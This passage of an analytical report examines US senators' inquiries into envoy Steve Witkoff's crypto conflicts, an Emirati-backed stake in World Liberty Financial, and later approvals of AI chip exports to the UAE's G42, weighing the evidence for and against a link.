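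The senators asked Witkoff why he had sold a $120 million interest in his property business but kept his crypto. His property company was also private, so the difficulty of quickly selling a stake in a young private company may not fully explain the difference. They also questioned him on the elements of Section 208, asking whether he had taken part in any matter in which he had a financial interest and whether he had a waiver for discussions of the UAE's access to chips. They gave him until 31 October to respond, and he has not replied publicly.

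### The November letter and the disclosure form

On 17 November, Warren and Chris Murphy wrote to three officials responsible for checking Witkoff's conflicts: Warrington; Scott Gast, the White House's ethics official; and Eric Ueland, by then the acting director of OGE. They asked for answers by 1 December. In the letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), they identified three faults in the form Witkoff had signed on 13 August.

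No ethics official had signed Witkoff's form, although the 60 days allowed for review had run out in October. This meant nobody had certified that one of the president's main negotiators was complying with ethics law. Almost two dozen other forms in the White House's database also lacked a signature.

The start date was also misleading. Witkoff's *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2025) lists 30 June 2025 as the date of his appointment and "None" for other federal posts in the previous 12 months. The senators pointed out that he had represented the administration in talks in Saudi Arabia and over Gaza in January and February. The omission matters to the chip case because Section 208 applied to him only while he was a federal employee, and the form implied that he joined the government six weeks after the framework.

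The senators' third complaint was that they could not tell how much of World Liberty Witkoff owned. He had listed it, without a separate value, as one of many investments inside Witkoff Holdings, a company worth over $50 million. They also complained that he had not specified which investment he had sold for $120 million. That criticism is weaker, since other senators and reporters had already identified the investment as an interest in his real estate company.

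Warren and Murphy asked when Witkoff first learned that MGX was interested in USD1, and which Emirati officials and MGX employees he had discussed it with. They also requested the dates of any conversations he had had about the coin with people at World Liberty since the inauguration. The answers would help establish what he knew while the administration was debating the chips. The senators also asked whether he had any written obligation to recuse himself from particular matters, and whether anyone was responsible for enforcing it.

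The senators' last question addressed the weakest part of the case. They asked for a legal analysis of whether MGX's "investment in WLF" and the chip agreement were parts of the same particular matter. If they were, Witkoff's stake gave him an interest in the whole matter, and the White House would have to explain how he had complied with Section 208. If they were separate, the senators asked what inquiry had led to that conclusion, including whether anyone had checked if the chip agreement influenced MGX's decision.

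The wording left room for evasion. MGX had invested in Binance, not in World Liberty, so the White House could have answered truthfully that there was no such investment. Other Emirati-backed buyers had reportedly invested in World Liberty itself, but that did not become public until early 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office was less careful in its press release, *Warren, Murphy Investigate Ethics Conflicts Related to Trump’s Envoy* (2025), which said Witkoff had reportedly brokered a deal with the UAE "that led to" the $2 billion investment. No one had established that the deal led to the investment, and the payment came before the framework.

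### The revised form and Witkoff's divestment

None of the three offices is known to have answered the senators publicly. But Gast signed a revised form on 12 December, 11 days after their deadline. In it, Witkoff (2025) listed his post as special envoy at the State Department from January to June 2025, though his own signature was still dated 13 August. The White House had therefore corrected two of the three faults, but it did not say whether it did so because of the letter.

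The third fault remained. The pseudonymous newsletter writer WLFireside (2026) compared the two versions in *The Form They Wouldn’t Sign* and found that World Liberty and SC Financial were still listed without a value, and that OGE had not certified either version. WLFireside treats the missing certification as a refusal, but it could equally mean that OGE had not finished its review.

Warrington came closest to addressing Section 208 in February 2026, after the sale of the World Liberty stake became public. He said Witkoff does not participate in official matters that could affect his financial interests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). A person close to Witkoff said he had only been briefed on the G42 negotiations. Warrington's statement is narrower than the earlier claim that Witkoff "did not participate"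 in the chip talks. It would still be true if Witkoff had taken part and the White House had decided that chips did not affect his stake.

Witkoff took more than a year to give up that stake. In September 2025 the White House said he was "still in the process of divesting". Witkoff (2026), *Public Financial Disclosure Report*, his annual form for 2025, again listed World Liberty and SC Financial. He also reported that he was still the managing member of Witkoff Holdings, through which he held them, and was in the process of resigning. No ethics official had signed the form when it became public in early September 2026, but the 60-day review period had not ended.

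Witkoff Holdings distributed $68,875,000 in cash and $38,063,819 in cryptocurrency to Steve Witkoff in 2025, a total of $106,938,819. Unchained put the company's 2024 distributions at $34 million. Witkoff did not break down the 2025 cash by source, and the company also owned hotels, property developments and a golf management business. His disclosure form therefore does not support the headline of ABC News' *Steve Witkoff earned nearly $107M from Trump-affiliated crypto venture, disclosures show* (2026), which attributes the whole sum to the crypto business. The cryptocurrency very likely came from his crypto interests, because nothing else he listed under the company would normally pay out in tokens. The form does not show how much of the total, if any, came from interest on the USD1 reserve.

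On 9 September 2026 a White House spokeswoman told ABC News that Witkoff had now "fully divested from World Liberty Financial". She gave no date or buyer in the statement ABC published. The sale does not settle whether he had a conflict of interest in the spring of 2025, because Section 208 depends on what an official owned when he participated in a matter.

### The inspectors general

The State Department's inspector general told Warren and Slotkin in a December 2025 letter that the office was evaluating their request, Semafor reported in *Sacks, Witkoff could face ethics probe over UAE deals* (Chalfant, 2025). Such an evaluation comes before any decision to investigate. Middle East Eye said the letter, dated 12 December, appeared to be a standard response that did not commit the office to any action. A representative declined to discuss "investigative matters" with Semafor, and the office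 has not announced a decision since.

The Commerce Department's inspector general has not replied publicly to the September letter. In February 2026 Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee that oversees export controls, joined with senior Democrats from several other House committees to ask the same office to investigate conflicts of interest behind the chip exports. The Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove (2026) said she planned to open her own investigation as the subcommittee's chair if Democrats won back the House. As chair, she would be able to call hearings, a power the senators had lacked.

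## The Emirati stake in World Liberty and the chip approvals that followed

When the senators wrote their 2025 letters, they did not know that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had already agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump had signed the contract four days before his father's inauguration. The Wall Street Journal revealed the sale on 31 January 2026, and a World Liberty spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it took place.

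The buyer was Aryam Investment 1, and its first instalment was $250 million. Of that, $187 million was meant for Trump family entities and at least $31 million for entities linked to the Witkoff family, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). The deal also gave G42's chief executive and general counsel two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, as House Oversight Democrats (2026) noted in a letter to the Commerce Department's inspector general. The general counsel was Marty Edelman, the lawyer close to Steve Witkoff.

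Warren later said that Trump himself had made $263 million from the deal, in a statement of 10 July 2026, Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). Her figure fits the reported terms if Aryam eventually paid in full. The Trump entities' $187 million was about 75% of the first instalment, and the House Democrats wrote that Trump personally owned 70% of one of those entities. If that entity received 75% of the whole price, his share would be:

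$500 million × 0.75 × 0.70 = $262.5 million.

### How the stake differs from the USD1 payment

| | World Liberty stake | USD1 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Contract signed January 2025 | Tokens created by 30 April 2025 |
| Payer | Aryam, backed by Sheikh Tahnoon | MGX, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon |
| What the payer bought | 49% of World Liberty | A minority stake in Binance |
| Price | $500 million | $2 billion |
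| Gain to the two families | At least $218 million from the first instalment | A share of the interest, at most about $80 million a year in total |
| Became public | 31 January 2026 | 1 May 2025 |

The stake is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the USD1 payment, because the families' companies received the purchase money itself instead of waiting to earn interest. The sale of the stake brought in the hundreds of millions of dollars that Warren and Merkley had expected from the USD1 payment, but it was a different transaction, so it does not make their estimate correct.

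Richard Blumenthal came closest to uncovering the sale. On 6 May 2025 he asked World Liberty who owned it, and a full answer should have mentioned Aryam. The press accounts of the lawyers' reply do not include a list of owners.

The stake may also have given MGX a commercial reason to pay in USD1. If Aryam already owned 49% of World Liberty in April 2025, investors backed by MGX's chairman stood to gain almost half of what World Liberty earned from the payment. MGX's spokeswoman did not mention this when she explained the choice of USD1 to the New York Times.

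It is unclear whether the ownership had changed hands by then. In May 2025 World Liberty's website still said that the Trump family's entity owned about 60% of the holding company, which is impossible if Aryam already owned 49%. The entity's share has since fallen to about 38%, according to Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026). That is what would remain of a 75% holding after selling 49% of it. At 38%, the entity would receive about $30 million of $80 million in annual interest, compared with $48 million at 60%.

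### The denials

World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, said that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had "any involvement whatsoever" in the sale and that any link to the chip decisions was "100% false" (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026, *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*, ABC News). He also objected to holding a private company to a "unique standard" when it raises capital. This defence is weak because few companies raising capital belong to the family of an incoming president.

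David Warrington, the White House counsel, said the president "has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities". That statement does not rule out that Trump knew about the sale. The White House again cited the trust Trump's children manage, but Bruggeman and Brennan pointed out that a blind trust would normally have an independent trustee.

Trump has gone further, telling columnist Ross Douthat in a CBS interview in November 2026 that he knew "nothing" about World Liberty, according to Basis Desk. He said that his sons ran the family business and that every president faced conflicts of interest. The sale had been public for nine months by the time of the interview, so his answer is hard to take literally. It is also weak evidence of what he knew in the spring of 2025, when his administration was negotiating over the chips. If he did not know about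 the Emirati money then, he could not have traded chips for it.

### The November 2025 authorisation

The May 2025 framework did not license any exports. In July, six months after the Aryam contract, Middle East Eye cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials worried about China were holding up the sales and still considering whether to sell to G42 directly.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved G42's purchases of "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The senators later described this as the sale of 35,000 chips, though that was the maximum. It is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 would have received under the proposal behind the framework. The approval required G42 to meet security and reporting requirements, which the statement does not specify. *UAE doubles down on US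 tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (Essaid, 2026) described a delivery in May 2026 as the UAE's first shipment of Nvidia's advanced chips.

Humain, a Saudi government-backed AI company, received approval for the same quantity on the same day. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) noted that the announcement coincided with the Saudi crown prince's visit to the United States. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes both approvals as part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy", in which the administration uses AI deals to strengthen ties with the Gulf. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador credited "sustained engagement between both governments" and cited Emirati investment in American data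 centres and energy.

The Saudi approval is the best evidence that G42 might have received its chips without the Emirati stake in World Liberty. The administration treated G42 and the Saudi company Humain alike, though Humain is not known to have bought any part of World Liberty.

### The July 2026 rule

The administration gave the UAE more favourable treatment on 10 July 2026, when BIS moved it to Country Group A:5. These country groups determine when exporters can use a licence exception, which lets them ship controlled goods without applying for a licence if they meet certain conditions. A:5 is for close partners such as the United Kingdom and Australia. The UAE had been in two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons.

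Countries in A:5 are eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that covers some military items, satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. But BIS limited the exception in the UAE to recipients it had approved. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* therefore disputes press reports that the rule removed licensing requirements, and says instead that it widened access to exceptions.

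BIS dealt with AI chips separately. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless every recipient is on an approved list. The list includes:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, and their subsidiaries

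For G42 and Core42, the approval covers only computing equipment and expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. They must become American companies by then or apply to keep it. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 planned to become a US company with mostly American owners.

The change matters because BIS usually uses licences to impose conditions on particular buyers, as Commerce did with G42 in November. G42 may have accepted similar conditions in another agreement, but BIS set out none in the rule. General bans on sales to certain users and for certain purposes still apply.

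BIS also promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers. It gave no reason for singling out MGX, which had paid in USD1.

Career staff at the Commerce Department had warned against giving the UAE such broad access, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. Its sources were three former officials with knowledge of the warnings and two other people. BIS called the UAE a "regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and said it had an export control officer stationed there. Political appointees may weigh diplomacy and security differently from staff, so overruling staff does not prove corruption. But it makes the reasons for the decision more important, and BIS did not publish a security assessment with the rule.

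### Timing and the rival explanations

One objection to the senators' argument from timing is that the administration had begun moving towards the Emirati position before MGX paid in USD1. The payment cannot explain that early shift, but the World Liberty stake could, because Eric Trump signed the contract for it before his father took office. However, the contract also preceded everything else Donald Trump did in his second term, so the order of events cannot show which decisions the stake affected.

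Unless Aryam paid the second $250 million instalment within four days of signing, it still owed that money when Trump took office. Until it paid, the families had a direct financial reason to keep Sheikh Tahnoon satisfied.

In June 2026 Warren published a report listing at least 10 policy actions that benefited the UAE after its investments in World Liberty. The number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States and the UAE are close military and commercial partners and some decisions in the UAE's favour were likely in any 18-month period. The delays in 2025 are also weak evidence either way, since they could mean that the stake gained the UAE nothing or that officials resisted pressure from above for a time.

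The July 2026 rule has a strong rival explanation. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that the UAE gained wider access to chips after helping the United States in its war with Iran. Emirati forces had bombed Iranian targets dozens of times and shot down hundreds of missiles, and the UAE had kept oil shipments moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to The Jerusalem Post, they cited India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major US defence partner in 2016.

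The Bureau of Industry and Security gave similar official reasons in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It cited Emirati support for the operation and the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which the Biden administration had granted in 2024. It also said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres.

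The war helps explain why the UAE moved ahead of its neighbours. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, had the same status. But the war cannot explain the November authorisation, which came before it, and does not obviously explain the promise to MGX. The war also made the Gulf riskier for American AI. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* cited Iranian missile strikes on Amazon data centres in Bahrain.

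An official can want both to reward an ally and to please the president's business partner, so evidence of the first motive does not rule out the second. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told ABC News that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, "but we've got no way to know that".

### The senators' requests in 2026

On 5 February 2026 Warren asked the Senate to pass a resolution she had introduced with Chris Van Hollen, Andy Kim and Elissa Slotkin, which condemned the chip exports and called on Trump to reverse them. In her speech, published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026), she said "now we know" why Trump had approved the chips: the UAE had "greased the skids" with its investment. The Journal had established that the investment took place, but not that it caused the approval.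 The Senate is not known to have adopted the resolution, which would not have bound the president.

Warren and four other ranking members wrote to the Republican chairmen of their committees on 23 June to ask for immediate hearings at which officials would explain under oath what they knew about the payments to the two families, and when (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They also cited a $1.4 billion arms sale and MGX's purchase of a stake in TikTok's American business.

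They described the USD1 payment more carefully than in 2025. They wrote that it had raised the stablecoin's market capitalization by almost $2 billion, and did not suggest that the families had received that money. None of the chairmen is known to have held a hearing in response. On 10 July, the day of the BIS announcement, Warren called for Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify.

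Later that month Warren used a stronger power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the Commerce Department to give the ranking member of the relevant committee, on request, information it has obtained under the export regulations. A minority senator can therefore demand some records without the chairman's agreement. On 23 July Warren requested information about a loophole that might let Chinese companies obtain advanced chips from TSMC through intermediaries, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). She gave Kessler until 7 August to respond.

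She did not invoke it on the UAE. In a letter to Lutnick on 5 August, also released by the Senate Banking Committee, she simply asked him to answer seven questions and set no deadline. She asked:

1. What security analysis had Commerce done before the change?
2. Why had it put the UAE in A:5 when the country belonged to none of the multilateral export control groups?
3. Had the departments of Energy, Defense and State taken part, and had anyone objected?
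4. How would BIS stop goods exported without a licence from being diverted?
5. Had it studied the UAE's history as a transit point for technology bound for China and Iran?
6. Had it assessed whether China's military or intelligence agencies might gain access to G42's chips?
7. Did it plan to admit other countries outside the multilateral groups?

The statute may have been poorly suited to these questions, because Warren mostly wanted the government's own analysis. It looks better suited to obtaining the licence applications for G42 and MGX, which exporters would have submitted to BIS.

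Warren based her suspicion on the World Liberty stake, but she did not mention the USD1 payment and asked no questions about World Liberty. She also overstated what G42 had received, writing that it could now obtain AI chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology" without a licence, although BIS had approved the company only for computing equipment.

House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked about the family's business more directly. In a letter on 19 August, they asked Lutnick whether he had ever discussed export controls on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. According to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026), Kessler had testified in July that he had not taken part in such conversations, but he did not say whether Lutnick had. Lutnick has not publicly answered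 either letter.

### The market-structure bill

The Democrats also tried to use the Clarity Act as leverage. The bill would set rules for trading digital assets and divide oversight of the industry between regulators. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, as MEXC noted, but it needed Democratic support in the Senate. Warren said Congress should not pass any crypto bill that lets the president and his family continue to profit from the industry. On 10 July 2026, Semafor reported that she and four other ranking members had criticized Trump for making $1.3 billion from crypto while he pressed Congress to legislate. Senators were preparing to release a new version of the bill despite several unresolved issues.

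The limit described in Senator Lummis's summary probably would not have prevented the Aryam sale, because Aryam bought company shares, not a digital asset, and bought them before Trump took office. A ban that covered such a deal would have to restrict what a president's family can own or sell.

Sheikh Tahnoon and his co-investors now also own 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). A federal banking regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks before that report, so the sheikh and the president's family now both stand to gain from a regulator's decision.

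### Subpoenas after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (PBS News, *After taking control of Congress, Democrats vow major probes*, 2026). From January 2027 they will be able to subpoena records and compel testimony. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) named Trump's business interests as a possible subject of investigation. *‘Lawyer up’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee had promised to investigate the Trump family's crypto deals. Warren would ordinarily become chair of the Banking Committee.

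Officials can still resist. If someone defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. Under Trump, the department might be less likely to act on a Democratic chair's referral, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026). Congress can also sue, but that takes time. After Democrats won the House in 2018, the first Trump administration often fought their demands in court, according to Covington's *Today's Press Release Could Be Tomorrow's Subpoena* (2026). World Liberty and BitGo may be easier targets than the White House because they are American companies and have weaker grounds for claiming that their records are privileged.

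Private lawsuits could also uncover documents. In October 2026 a shareholder in Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty over more than $2 billion in deals linked to the UAE, alleging that the profits violated the Constitution. World Liberty replied that it follows all US laws (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). The plaintiff will probably first have to show that the deals harmed them personally. The earlier suit by members of Congress ended because they could not show such harm.

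G42's licence-free access expires about three months after the new Congress meets. If G42 becomes an American company to keep that access, Congress will be able to subpoena it more easily.
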